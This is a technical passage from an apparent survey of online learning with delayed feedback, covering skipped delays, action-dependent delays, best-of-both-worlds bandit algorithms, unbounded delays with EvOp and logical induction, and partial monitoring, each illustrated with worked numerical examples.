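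Bistritz and colleagues' doubling scheme doesn't need this information, but its bound is of order √(K²T ln K) + √(D ln K). Having K² in place of K raises the first term from 480 to 1,517 in the running example (K = 10, T = 10,000).

Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm from the previous section needs no guess about the delays, because it sets its learning rate from the number of outstanding observations, which the agent can always count.

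György and Joulani tune Exp3 with the same kind of information in *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits*. They also prove the first high-probability bound that adapts to the delays. Their proof uses implicit exploration, which divides each observed cost by slightly more than the probability of choosing that action so that no single estimate can become extremely large.

The bound depends on the labels. In a harder version of the problem, an action's cost arrives in pieces over the next d_max rounds, and the agent sees only the sum of what arrives in each round. According to Thune and colleagues, the best bound for this version is of order √(d_max KT ln K), which is tight up to the factor √(ln K). As before, the delay multiplies K instead of adding to it. With d_max = 100, the bound is about 4,800 in the example, the same as for interleaved Exp3.

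### Skipping the longest delays

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 rounds have a delay of 5,000 rounds each and the rest have none. The total delay D is 500,000, so the delay term √(D ln K) is about 1,073. But an agent that ignored the feedback from those 100 rounds would add at most 100 to its regret, because the loss in any round is at most 1.

Thune and colleagues use this observation in a wrapper called Skipper, which passes feedback to a bandit algorithm only if the feedback's delay is below a threshold β. The regret is at most the number of skipped rounds plus the algorithm's regret on the others. Skipping also helps because their proof for Exp3 requires a learning rate below about 1/(11 d_max), where d_max is the longest delay, so a single delay of 5,000 raises the bound to over 125,000 in a game of 10,000 rounds. With Skipper, all the feedback that the algorithm receives has a delay below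 β.

Skipping can make the regret bound grow more slowly with T. In one of their examples, the feedback from the first √(KT/ln K) rounds (about 208 here) arrives only at the end of the game, and all other feedback is immediate. The ordinary bound grows as T^(3/4), while the bound with skipping grows as √T.

Skipping a round with delay d lowers √(D ln K) by about (d/2)√(ln K / D) but adds 1 to the bound. Skipping therefore lowers the bound overall when d is larger than about 2√(D/ln K), which is the best threshold. This threshold is difficult to set because D should be the total delay of only the rounds the agent keeps, which depends on the threshold.

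Thune and colleagues' method for finding the threshold again requires the agent to know each delay when it acts. Zimmert and Seldin remove this requirement:

1. Count every outstanding observation at first, and keep a running total D̃ of the counts.
2. Once an observation has been outstanding for more than √(D̃/ln K) rounds, stop counting it.
3. Set the learning rate from D̃ instead of the full total delay.

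Waiting before step 2 does little harm. The agent gives up on at most about √(D̃ ln K) observations, each after about √(D̃/ln K) rounds, so these waits total at most about D̃ rounds. The agent can still use late feedback to update its cost estimates, because "skipping" affects only the learning rate.

Write |S| for the number of rounds in a set S, and D_rest for the total delay of all the other rounds. The resulting bound is

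regret ≤ 4√(KT) + 10 · min over S of (|S| + √(D_rest ln K)),

apart from a small correction when delays are very short. In the example with 100 long delays, this is about 2,265, compared with 4,300 for the version without skipping. But skipping is not always useful. In the server outage example from the previous section, where 500 rounds of feedback arrive together, skipping all 500 rounds costs 500 and keeping them costs about 536.

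*A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin, 2022) proves a lower bound of the same order for uneven delays. Knowing the delays in advance therefore doesn't improve the order of the worst-case bound.

### When the delay depends on the action or its cost

Every result so far assumes that the delays do not depend on the agent's actions. In practice, one action may take longer to evaluate than another, and bad outcomes may take longer to appear than good ones.

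A lender offers two types of loan and counts a default as a cost of 1. Type A loans default 20% of the time, and the lender learns every outcome quickly. Type B loans default 40% of the time, and the lender learns of repayments quickly, but a default takes a year to confirm. After 100 type B loans, the lender has seen about 60 repayments and no defaults, so the average observed cost is 0 and type B looks better than type A. Even when half the defaults have been confirmed, the observed default rate is only 20 out of 80, or 25%.

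*Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki et al., 2021) studies this bias for random costs and notes that it can run in opposite directions for different actions. If good news about type A also arrived late, the lender would see only type A's defaults and would overestimate its cost while underestimating type B's.

The lender can protect itself by counting the missing outcomes. With 60 repayments and 40 unknowns, the average cost of these loans is between 0 and 0.4, so the lender can't conclude that type B is better. If an agent takes the same action in every round, the average number of missing outcomes settles at the expected delay E[d]. After n rounds, the missing share is about E[d]/n, which falls below the gap Δ between two actions once n exceeds E[d]/Δ. Each mistaken choice until then adds Δ to the regret, so the delay still adds about E[d] to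 the total instead of multiplying it.

An agent may not even know how many outcomes are missing. A shop that hears nothing from a customer can't tell whether a purchase is late or will never happen. Manegueu and Vernade (2020), in *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*, allow for this uncertainty and for delay distributions that differ between actions and may have very long tails. They find that in many cases the delays raise long-run regret by at most a constant factor. But their guarantee that holds for all gaps at once is weaker than the one without delay.

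Sometimes the delay is itself the cost, as when a router must choose the fastest path for a data packet. Schlisselberg, Cohen and Lancewicki (2024), in *Delay as Payoff in MAB*, prove that the extra regret is then of order d*, the expected delay of the best action, instead of the longest possible delay. If a packet hasn't arrived after 50 milliseconds, the agent already knows that its cost is at least 50 milliseconds, so it can reject a slow path without waiting for the packet.

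These results treat the actions separately. In a linear bandit, each action has a list of n known features, and its expected cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights, so one observation helps to estimate the cost of many actions. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, examine when this sharing still helps if observations arrive late. The table gives the regret that delay adds when costs are random, ignoring constants and logarithms.

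| Delays | K separate actions | Linear costs with n features |
|---|---|---|
| Random, may depend on the action | largest E[d] of any action | largest E[d] of any action |
| Set by an adversary, may depend on the action | σ_max | σ_max |
| Random, may depend on the cost | largest E[d] of any action | √n × largest E[d] of any action |
| Proportional to the cost | d* | d_max |

If delays don't depend on the realised cost, linear bandits do as well as ordinary ones. When the delays are random, a bound based on the median delay also holds. Even infinite delays therefore do limited harm if they affect fewer than half of each action's observations. If delays do depend on the cost, the missing observations distort the estimate of weights shared by all actions. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that the factor of √n is then unavoidable. In some linear problems where the delay is proportional to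 the cost, extra regret of order d_max is also unavoidable, even though the best action has no delay.

Adversarial costs with action-dependent delays are harder to analyse. *Nonstochastic Bandits and Experts with Arm-Dependent Delays* (van der Hoeven, 2021) proves bounds that depend only on the costs and delays of the best action, so poor actions with long delays have little effect on them. With bandit feedback, these bounds require the agent to see how many costs are missing. Without that information, the paper still obtains a regret bound by modifying Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm.

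### A limit on how many decisions the agent can track

An agent may not be able to track every decision until its feedback arrives. For example, a clinic that treats many patients may have enough staff to follow up only 10 at a time. *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (2025) models this limit with a tracking set of at most C past decisions. If a decision isn't in the set when its cost arrives, the agent never observes that cost.

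The proof for Exp3 gives a rough idea of the effect. With a fixed delay d, the agent can track each decision with probability q = C/(d + 1), which keeps the average number of tracked decisions within C. It divides each observed cost by q as well as by the probability of the action, so the estimates remain correct on average but are noisier. The noise per round rises from K to K/q, while the delay term stays the same. The regret is then of order

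√((KT(d + 1)/C + dT) ln K).

With d = 100 and unlimited capacity, this is about 1,590. A capacity of 10 raises it to about 2,150, and a capacity of 1 to about 5,060. Capacity beyond about K places helps little, because the delay term is then the larger of the two.

For fixed delays, the 2025 paper contains an algorithm that achieves minimax regret by dividing the rounds into batches, and it includes matching lower bounds. Unequal delays are harder because a few observations with very long delays can fill the tracking set. If the agent drops them too early, it never learns from slow feedback, but if it waits too long, it misses other feedback. One of the paper's scheduling methods balances these risks by sampling a "proxy delay". The algorithms with a strict limit C on the number of tracked decisions assume that C is at least of order ln T, but a version that limits only the average number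 doesn't need this assumption.

### Early signals before the full cost

An online shop may have to wait 30 days to learn whether an advertisement led to a purchase, but it can see immediately whether the visitor left, read the page or filled a basket. In the model of *Delayed Bandits* (2023), each action leads to one of S states, and the agent sees at once which state it reached. The cost depends only on that state and arrives later. The same action may lead to different states in different rounds.

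If each state has a fixed average cost, the agent can use the early signal to avoid most of the waiting. It needs late feedback only to learn the S averages, one per state. Once the shop knows how often a full basket leads to a purchase, it can evaluate a new advertisement from the baskets it sees that day. This saves a lot of time when there are three states and a thousand advertisements.

If an adversary can change the cost of each state in every round, the signal may be worthless. Suppose there are at least as many states as actions and each action always leads to its own state. The agent then learns nothing from seeing the state, because it already knows which action it took. The game is an ordinary bandit problem with delay, so the lower bound from the previous section applies. An early signal therefore reduces the worst-case regret only if its relationship to the final cost is stable.

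### One algorithm for random and adversarial costs

Random costs allow much lower regret than adversarial ones, with or without delay, but an agent that doesn't know which kind it faces can incur extra regret by assuming either one. If it assumes random costs and permanently drops an action that looks bad, an adversary can set that action's cost to 0 from then on. If it assumes an adversary, it may keep exploring poor actions for too long.

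Masoudian and colleagues use Zimmert and Seldin's two-part regulariser with different learning rates. Their proof relies on a technique called self-bounding, which is easiest to follow without delay. Let p be the probability of an action in round t, and let Δ be the gap between its average cost and the best action's. The action adds Δp to the regret R in that round. The general analysis gives an upper bound U on the regret, to which the action contributes at most a√(p/t) for some constant a. Since R ≤ U, it follows that R ≤ 2U − R, so the action's contribution in round t is at most

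2a√(p/t) − Δp ≤ a²/(Δt),

whatever the value of p. Adding this up over T rounds gives about (a²/Δ) ln T. The same algorithm that has √T regret against an adversary therefore has logarithmic regret when costs are random.

Delay complicates this argument because the agent's probabilities change between an action and its feedback. Masoudian and colleagues prove that no probability more than doubles during that time if the learning rates start low enough. How low they must start depends on the longest delay, d_max, so the agent must know d_max in advance. Their 2024 follow-up reduces how much a few very long delays worsen the regret bound.

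Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, take a different approach. Their algorithm starts by assuming random costs and checks this assumption as it goes:

1. Play all active actions with equal probability, and demote any action that is clearly worse than the best.
2. Continue to play demoted actions occasionally. Halve an action's probability each time enough new data confirm that it is poor, and double it (up to its initial level) if the action starts to look better.
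3. If the costs behave in ways that would be very unlikely under a fixed distribution, switch permanently to an algorithm for adversarial costs.

Feedback on an action may arrive after the agent has changed that action's probability. The algorithm stores this feedback and uses it if the probability returns to what it was when the agent took the action, so most late feedback isn't wasted.

The table compares the bounds, with constants dropped. The example has a fixed delay of 100 and nine actions that each cost 0.1 more than the best. All the bounds for random costs also include the sum of (ln T)/Δ_i over the nine worse actions. Δ_avg is the average gap over all K actions, and Φ is the smaller of d_max K^(2/3) and √(D K^(2/3)).

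| Result | Added by delay, random costs | Example | Regret, adversarial costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joulani and colleagues, 2013 | σ_max Σ Δ_i | 90 | no guarantee |
| Masoudian and colleagues, 2022 | σ_max Σ 1/(Δ_i ln K) + d_max K^(1/3) ln K | 4,405 | √(KT) + √(D ln K) + d_max K^(1/3) ln K |
| Masoudian and colleagues, 2024 | σ_max Σ 1/(Δ_i ln K) + Φ | 4,373 | √(KT) + √D + Φ + Kσ_max |
| Schlisselberg and colleagues, 2025 | σ_max Δ_avg ln K | 21 | √(KT ln T) + √D |
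| Lower bound | σ_max Δ_avg | 9 | √(KT) + √D |

The 2025 result closes the gap up to logarithmic factors. The delay term in its theorem includes an ln K that the abstract omits. The result also improves on the 2013 bound, which applies only to random costs. The earlier combined algorithms have large regret bounds when the gaps between the actions' average costs are small, because those gaps appear in the denominator. At T = 10,000, the 2022 delay term for random costs is nearly three times as large as the adversarial one, √(D ln K), which is about 1,517. The random-cost term becomes smaller only after about 84,000 rounds.

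But the new algorithm has large constants. One of its checks for adversarial costs compares an estimate of the regret with a threshold of at least 272√(KT ln T), which is about 261,000 in the example. The agent can't lose more than 10,000 in 10,000 rounds, so this check can never trigger. With ten actions, the threshold is below T only when T exceeds about 12 million.

### Contexts, curved costs and games

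In a contextual bandit problem, the agent sees information before each choice, such as a visitor's browsing history, and the comparator is the best rule for turning that information into an action. In *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Levy, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove an optimal bound of order √(KT ln N) + √(D ln N) for a list of N rules. But their algorithm keeps a weight for every rule, which is impractical for long lists.

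The practical alternative is a regression program that predicts the cost of each action in each context. Levy and colleagues show that even if the program's predictions are perfect without delay, a delay of a single round can make the regret linear in T. This can happen because the program might return a different function in each round that is correct only for that round's context, which makes a function from an earlier round useless.

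They therefore also assume that the program is stable, so that the squared changes in its predictions add up to at most β, and that feedback arrives in the order of the decisions. The delay term is then √(d_max D β). For a finite class of M possible cost functions, they construct a program with β ≤ ln M, which makes the delay term at most √(d_max D ln M). Their lower bound for this term is √(D ln M), which is smaller by a factor of √d_max. In a game of 10,000 rounds with a fixed delay of 100 and β = 1, the upper bound on the delay term is 10,000, the same as the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing.

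For continuous choices, curved costs allow much lower regret, but earlier algorithms for delayed feedback needed to know the type and amount of curvature. Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*, remove this requirement. Their regret bounds include extra factors, but these grow only with ln ln T. They run several algorithms, each suited to a different kind of cost, and combine their choices with a weighting method similar to Hedge. The regret this combining adds depends on how much the algorithms' results differ, and curvature keeps it small. Ordinary Hedge would add √T regret, which would cancel the benefit of curvature.

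The benefit shrinks as delays grow. For strongly convex costs, the delay term is the same as in Ryabchenko and colleagues' bound. At T = 10,000 and a fixed delay of 5, the whole bound is about 55, compared with 245 for general convex costs (constants dropped). At a delay of 100, the bounds are about 930 and 1,005. The algorithm also needs the slope of each cost function, so the result doesn't cover bandit feedback.

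In a zero-sum game, each player's cost is the other's gain. If both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium, with an error of at most the sum of their regrets divided by T. Without delay, two players who use the same "optimistic" algorithm, which predicts the next slope from the last one, can keep the sum of their regrets below a constant however long they play. But with a delay of one round, this bound can fail for a standard algorithm of this type.

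*Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that restores fast learning in smooth games without requiring the players to know the delays. Ordinary optimistic methods keep each new point close to the previous one, but this algorithm keeps it close to several earlier points, including those whose feedback has just arrived, because the error in predicting a late slope depends on how far the player has moved from those earlier points. A player's regret is of order σ_max + 1 if the opponent uses the same algorithm, and √(T + D) against any other opponent. Ignoring constants, with a fixed delay of 100 and T = 10,000, the average regret per round is about 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

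Both rates are optimal, and interleaving can't achieve them together. Esposito and colleagues show that a version of BOLD matches the first rate, but no version comes within a factor of √(1 + ln(σ_max + 1)) of the second. For σ_max = 100, this factor is about 2.4.

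## What if the wait for feedback keeps growing?

When delays stay bounded, an agent's average regret shrinks as the game goes on. But in some problems, each decision takes longer to check than the one before it.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study one such problem, which is predicting the results of computations too large to run. For example, a physics simulator can quickly show where a ball ends up in a small environment. A learner could train on many small runs, use them to predict medium-sized runs, and then move on to large ones. By the time the computer finishes a medium-sized run, the learner is already predicting much larger ones, so the wait for each answer keeps growing.

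In this model, an environment produces an endless sequence of random outcomes, and the learner predicts each one in turn. Outcomes can arrive arbitrarily late, and some never arrive. The learner has a possibly infinite list of forecasters, each of which may abstain from some predictions. Once an outcome arrives, the learner can work out the cost of every forecaster's prediction, so the feedback is full-information. The comparator is the best forecaster on the list.

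### The best forecaster keeps falling behind

Suppose the forecasters predict tosses of fair coins. They predict the kth coin 10^(k−1) times before they see how it landed, so they predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, and the third 100 times. Each prediction is a probability p of heads, and its loss is (1 − p)² if the coin lands heads and p² if it lands tails.

Earlier coins give no information about the current one, so the expected cost of a prediction is

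½(1 − p)² + ½p² = ¼ + (p − ½)².

The best prediction is always 0.5, which gives a loss of 1/4 every time. Always predicting heads with certainty gives an expected loss of 1/2, twice as much.

After five coins, the forecasters have made 11,111 predictions, 10,000 of them about the fifth coin. The forecaster that always says 0.5 has a total cost of about 2,778. If the fifth coin lands heads, the gambler's total is at most 1,111, even if the first four coins all landed tails. The better forecaster is then behind by at least 1,667, or 15% of the highest possible cost. If the sixth coin lands tails, the gambler falls far behind, but it can retake the lead on the seventh. The latest toss decides which forecaster is ahead because each coin counts for about nine times as much as all the earlier ones together.

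No learner can avoid this problem if the list also contains a gambler that always predicts tails. However the latest coin lands, one of the two gamblers has a cost of zero on more than 90% of the n predictions so far, so its total cost is at most n/10. Every learner has an expected cost of at least n/4, so its expected regret is at least 0.15n after the last prediction on each coin, and its average regret can't go to zero.

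This regret comes from the gamblers' luck. In expectation, the forecaster that always predicts 0.5 beats each gambler by n/4. The basic game also has a luckiest action, but its tosses are independent and mostly cancel out, so luck adds only about √T to the regret. In the coin example, a single toss determines 90% of the total.

### Delays that grow as fast as the game

If the delay in round t is proportional to t, the total delay D grows like T². The delay bound of order √D then grows like T, as fast as the largest possible regret, so it guarantees nothing. At the end of the fifth coin, D is about 50.5 million. The simple bound from the earlier proof, for Hedge with delayed updates and three forecasters, is then about 14,900, which is more than the number of predictions. Playing longer doesn't help, because D is about 0.41n² at the end of every later coin, where n is the number of predictions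 made by then. Skipping the longest delays doesn't help either, because the learner would have to skip a fixed share of all rounds.

Bistritz and colleagues give an example with ordinary actions and a delay of exactly t in round t. In a game of 10,000 rounds, no feedback from the last 5,000 arrives in time. If all ten actions cost 0 in the first half, Exp3 chooses each with equal probability throughout the game. If one action costs 0 and the other nine cost 1 in the second half, its expected regret is 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,500.

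Delays can grow without causing linear regret if they grow more slowly than t, the round number. If the delay at round t is √t, for example, the total delay D grows like T^(3/2) and the regret like T^(3/4).

### Giving later rounds less weight

Discounting later rounds is one possible remedy. If the cost in round t has weight 1/t, each coin has roughly the same total weight, and the gamblers' luck averages out over many coins.

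Garrabrant and colleagues reject this as a general solution because an environment can repeat its coins even more often. Suppose the forecasters predict the kth coin 10^(10^k) times. The sum of 1/t over the first n rounds is about ln n, so the total weight at the end of the kth coin is about 10^k ln 10. The total one coin earlier was a tenth of that, so the latest coin again has 90% of the weight. Other weights might work for this environment, but Garrabrant and colleagues argue that tailoring them to each environment amounts to hardcoding the best forecaster from the start.

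Bistritz and colleagues show how much discounting can achieve when the learner knows roughly how fast delays grow. They choose weights η_t that never increase, and define the average weighted regret as the expected value of

Σ_t η_t (c_t(A_t) − c_t(a*)) / Σ_t η_t,

where a* is the action with the lowest weighted total cost. Exp3 uses the same η_t as its learning rates. Apart from feedback that arrives too late to use, the numerator is at most of order

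ln K + K Σ_t η_t² + Σ_t η_t² d_t,

where d_t is the delay in round t. The average therefore goes to zero if the weights add up to infinity while Σ_t η_t² d_t stays finite and η_t d_t stays bounded. For delays of up to t, the weights η_t = 1/(t ln(t + 1)) meet these conditions. The table gives the results for Exp3, without constants.

| Delay in round t is at most | Regret | Average weighted regret |
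|---|---|---|
| t^(1/4) | T^(5/8) | (ln T) / T^(3/8) |
| t^(3/4) | T^(7/8) | (ln T) / T^(1/8) |
| t | T | 1 / ln ln T |
| t ln t | T | 1 / ln ln ln T |

The method can handle delays slightly longer than t ln t, but it fails if the delay limit grows so fast that the sum of its reciprocals is finite, as with t².

The coin example is within this range because its delays are always less than 9t, so the learner can use the weights for delays proportional to t without knowing any individual delay. In the environment with 10^(10^k) repetitions, however, feedback on the first prediction of a new coin in round t takes about t^10 rounds to arrive, which is far too long for these weights. The objection to reweighting therefore holds when nothing limits the growth of the delays. But it seems too strong when the learner knows such a limit, for example from how a program's running time grows with the size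 of its input, since this requires much less information than knowing the best forecaster.

The larger problem is that weighted regret counts late rounds very little. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the weights 1/(t ln(t + 1)) give the first round about 36% of the total weight and the last 5,000 rounds only about 2%. An agent could choose badly throughout the second half and still have low weighted regret. Convergence is also extremely slow, since 1/ln ln T falls to 0.1 only when T reaches about 10^9566.

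Bistritz and colleagues mainly want to find equilibria by simulating games, where the costs incurred do no harm. If both players' average weighted regret in a zero-sum game goes to zero, the weighted averages of their strategies approach an equilibrium, even when their ordinary regret is linear. This result helps little when an agent has to bear the costs.

### EvOp: testing one prediction at a time

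Garrabrant and colleagues keep all the weights equal but compare forecasters on far fewer predictions. The gamblers do well because they can make thousands of predictions about the same coin before any feedback arrives. The algorithm EvOp (short for "eventually optimal") allows only one of those predictions to count. For each pair of forecasters and each whole number m, it selects test rounds as follows:

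1. Find a round in which the two forecasters' predictions differ by more than 1/m.
2. Wait for the outcome of that round, then record both costs.
3. Look for the next disagreement of this size among the predictions made after that outcome arrived.

A forecaster's score against a rival is the sum, over these test rounds, of

its cost − the rival's cost − ερ/(2m²).

Lower scores are better. ρ measures how strongly the cost function curves upwards (2 for squared error), and ε is a constant between 0 and 1. EvOp finds each forecaster's worst score over all rivals and all values of m, with an adjustment that favours forecasters near the top of the list. It then copies the prediction of the forecaster whose worst score is lowest.

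In the coin example, each coin is one test of the heads gambler against the forecaster that always says 0.5. The gambler's cost is 1/4 lower if the coin lands heads and 3/4 higher if it lands tails, so its total cost on the tests is lower only if there are more than three heads for every tail. The probability of this is about 19% after five coins and 0.6% after 20. But over all predictions, the gambler has the lower total cost after about half of all coins, however long the game lasts.

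By Theorem 1, if the list contains an optimal forecaster for some subsequence of the predictions, the difference between EvOp's loss and that forecaster's loss goes to zero on that subsequence. This holds because an optimal forecaster's worst score stays bounded, while the worst score of any forecaster whose predictions keep differing from the optimal ones by more than some fixed amount grows without limit.

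The small term ερ/(2m²) is needed because the list may be infinite, so some rival could be ahead by luck at any time. The term favours the forecaster being tested, so a rival needs a larger lead the longer the tests continue. It can't protect a bad forecaster for long, because the cost function is strongly convex. If a prediction is more than 1/m from the optimal one, its average cost is at least ρ/(2m²) higher than the optimal prediction's, which is more than the term allows.

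The theorem depends on strong assumptions. "Optimal" means that the forecaster minimises the expected cost of every prediction, given everything observed so far, and that all the outcomes it predicts eventually arrive. The cost function must be strongly convex and can't be infinitely steep. If the best forecaster on the list always predicted 0.6 in the coin example, the theorem would guarantee nothing, even though 0.6 is much better than either gambler's prediction. Garrabrant and colleagues leave convergence to the best available forecaster as an open problem.

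The proof also covers only random outcomes, whereas the result of a computation is fixed. Extending it would require a definition of sequences that look random to every forecaster with limited computing power, and the paper has no satisfactory one.

EvOp can also take extremely long to converge. Suppose the outcome of round n arrives by round g(n), and the forecasters always disagree again between round t and round h(t). Each test may require waiting for an outcome and then for a new disagreement, so the time needed for several tests comes from applying g and h alternately, once each per test. In the coin example, every additional test multiplies the number of rounds by about ten. With three forecasters and the constants in the proof, guaranteeing convergence with 99% probability takes more than 1,500 coins, or over 10^1500 predictions. Garrabrant and colleagues say that calling their bounds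 "weak" is an understatement.

### Deferred feedback in logical induction

EvOp treats each prediction separately, so its probabilities for a statement and its negation may not add up to 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem for mathematical statements that a learner has to judge before it can prove or disprove them. The paper treats the learner's probabilities as market prices. A share that pays $1 if a statement is true costs the statement's current probability in dollars. A learner is a "logical inductor" if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

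Their paper includes a version of the coin example based on the digits of π. The statements come in blocks of one, ten, a hundred, and so on. Every statement in a block claims that the same extremely distant digit is even, and each block uses a different digit. If the learner has no quick way to predict these digits, 50% is the right probability for every new statement. Yet the share of true statements so far swings back and forth forever, so a learner that assigns the right probabilities usually looks badly calibrated.

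The traders have less influence in this market. A trader that buys every share at 50 cents makes a large profit when a digit is even, but it risks losing 50 cents on each of the 10^(k−1) shares in the kth group. Its possible losses have no limit, so it doesn't count as exploiting the market, and the learner doesn't have to change its prices in response.

Logical inductors handle deferred feedback with a restriction much like EvOp's. If the learner can work out whether each statement in a subsequence is true before it has to assign a probability to the next one, its probabilities on that subsequence are unbiased, meaning their long-run average matches the share of true statements. In the π example, such a subsequence has to be even sparser than one statement per group, because the positions of the digits grow so fast that the learner can't compute one digit before the next group begins.

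The learner can do better when every statement in a sequence is provable. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The learner can quickly write down the claim that the program does so on a particular input, but can prove it only by running the program. For any sequence of provable statements that can be written down quickly, the probability a logical inductor assigns to the nth statement on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs take.

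The proof uses a hypothetical trader that buys one share when the price is below 1 − ε, waits until the statement is proven, and only then buys another. The trader gains at least ε each time and never risks more than $1, so its profits would be unlimited if the price fell below 1 − ε infinitely often. Because the trader can wait as long as it needs to, the argument works for any delay, but it also gives no limit on how long the learner takes to recognise the pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical.

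## What if the agent never sees the cost of its own action?

When feedback is late, the agent eventually learns what an action cost, but in some problems it never does. A spam filter that moves a message to the junk folder rarely receives feedback on whether the message mattered, and a manufacturer that scraps a part without testing it never learns whether the part was sound.

Partial monitoring is the standard model of problems in which the agent never sees the cost of its own action. An oblivious adversary chooses an outcome for each round from a finite list, and the agent chooses one of K actions. A cost matrix gives the cost of each action under each outcome, and a signal matrix gives what the agent sees. The agent knows both matrices from the start but observes only the signals. Full-information and bandit games are special cases of partial monitoring.

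*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) illustrates the theory with a simplified spam filter. The example here has the same structure. An agent handles 1,000,000 items, each good or bad, and can pass, block or inspect each one.

| Action | Cost if good | Cost if bad | Signal if good | Signal if bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 1 | nothing | nothing |
| Block | 1 | 0 | nothing | nothing |
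| Inspect | c | c | "good" | "bad" |

Only an inspection reveals whether an item is bad, and it costs c either way. The comparator is again the best single action. If 10% of the items are bad and c is 1/4, passing everything costs 100,000, inspecting everything costs 250,000 and blocking everything costs 900,000.

### Estimating differences between costs

Exp3's importance weighting also works with signals that aren't costs, as long as the agent can use them to estimate the differences between the actions' costs. Suppose each outcome adds the same amount to the cost of every action, and no signal shows how much. The agent can't estimate any action's cost, but the added amount cancels out of the regret.

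In the inspection game, passing costs 1 more than blocking if the item is bad and 1 less if it is good. An agent that inspects with probability p can record 1/p when it finds a bad item, −1/p when it finds a good one, and 0 when it doesn't inspect. On average, the recorded value equals the true difference in cost.

A game is globally observable if the agent can do this for every pair of actions that matters. Formally, for each such pair a and b there must be a function v with

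cost(a, i) − cost(b, i) = Σ_e v(e, signal(e, i)) for every outcome i,

where the sum runs over all K actions e. The agent takes an action, looks up v for the signal it sees, and divides by the probability of that action.

Only pairs of neighbouring actions matter. Let u be the share of bad items. Per item, always passing costs u, always blocking costs 1 − u and always inspecting costs c. With c = 1/4, passing is cheapest when u is below 25%, inspecting is cheapest between 25% and 75%, and blocking is cheapest above 75%. The range where an action is cheapest is called its "cell". Two actions are neighbours if their cells share a border, so inspecting is a neighbour of both passing and blocking, which are not neighbours of each other. With more than two outcomes, the cells are regions in the space of outcome frequencies, and the cells of neighbours meet along a whole face.

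A game is locally observable if the agent can estimate the difference in cost between any two neighbouring actions using only actions that also have the lowest cost whenever those two tie for lowest. The agent most needs information when two neighbours have almost the same cost, and in such a game the actions that provide it then cost little more than the best action.

### The four classes of games

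The classification theorem gives the minimax regret of every finite partial monitoring game:

- 0 if no two actions are neighbours, because one action is then always at least as cheap as the others;
- about √T, up to logarithmic factors, if the game is locally observable and has neighbouring actions;
- of order T^(2/3) if the game is globally but not locally observable;
- linear in T if the game is not globally observable.

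Lattimore and Szepesvári call these classes trivial, easy, hard and hopeless. The agent knows both matrices, so it can work out which class its game is in before it starts. Small changes to the inspection game produce games in all four classes.

If a bad item does no harm, passing is always optimal, so an agent that passes everything has zero regret and needs no signals. The same is true of an agent that inspects everything if c = 0.

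**Inspecting costs less than 1/2.** The agent can estimate the difference in cost between passing and inspecting from inspections alone, by taking v = 1 − c for a bad item and v = −c for a good one. It can compare blocking with inspecting in the same way. Each pair of neighbouring actions includes inspecting, so the game is locally observable and the regret rate is √T.

**When inspecting costs more than 1/2**, it is never the cheapest action, because at least one of passing and blocking costs at most 1/2 per item on average. Passing and blocking are then neighbours, with a tie at u = 50%. Neither produces a signal, so the agent can only learn which is cheaper by inspecting, which costs more than either of them at the tie. The game is therefore globally but not locally observable, and worst-case regret grows as T^(2/3).

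**Without inspection**, every item produces the same signal. If the adversary tosses a coin to decide whether all the items are good or all are bad, the agent's expected cost is T/2 whatever it does, while the better action costs 0. The regret is therefore at least T/2, or 500,000 here.

| Inspection game | Class | Rate | Order at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing never costs anything | Trivial | 0 | 0 |
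| c between 0 and 1/2 | Easy | √T | 1,000 |
| c above 1/2 | Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| No inspection | Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 |

When c is exactly 1/2, inspecting has the lowest expected cost only at u = 50%, where it ties with passing and blocking. Lattimore and Szepesvári call such an action, which is never the only best one, degenerate. An agent can still gain information from it by moving the same amount of probability from passing and from blocking to inspecting, which leaves its expected cost unchanged. The rate is therefore still √T up to logarithmic factors.

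In larger games, checking observability requires linear algebra. *An α-regret analysis of Adversarial Bilateral Trade* (2022) contains a worked example about a broker who sets prices for a seller and a buyer. In a version with four outcomes, the costs of two neighbouring actions differ by 1/2, 1/6, −1/6 and −1/2 in outcomes 1 to 4. The signals from these actions can't distinguish outcome 1 from outcome 2, so any estimate of the difference based on them is the same for both. Since the true differences are 1/2 and 1/6, the game isn't locally observable. Signals from other actions supply the missing information, so the game is globally observable, and its regret is at least of order T^(2/3).

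### How the theorem came together

Aldo Rustichini began the study of partial monitoring in 1999 with a different definition of regret, which is meaningful even in hopeless games. Roughly, it compares the agent's cost with the lowest cost it could guarantee against every mix of outcomes that fits the signals. Without inspection, every mix of good and bad items fits, so the lowest cost the agent can guarantee is 1/2 per item, which it achieves by tossing a fair coin.

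Piccolboni and Schindelhauer introduced the present definition to the field in 2001, and with it a form of exponential weights with regret of order T^(3/4), or about 31,600 for a million items. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) also credits them with showing that regret is linear without global observability. In 2006, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz reduced the rate to T^(2/3) and proved that some games allow no lower rate. They knew that many other games allow √T, and asked how to tell the two kinds apart.

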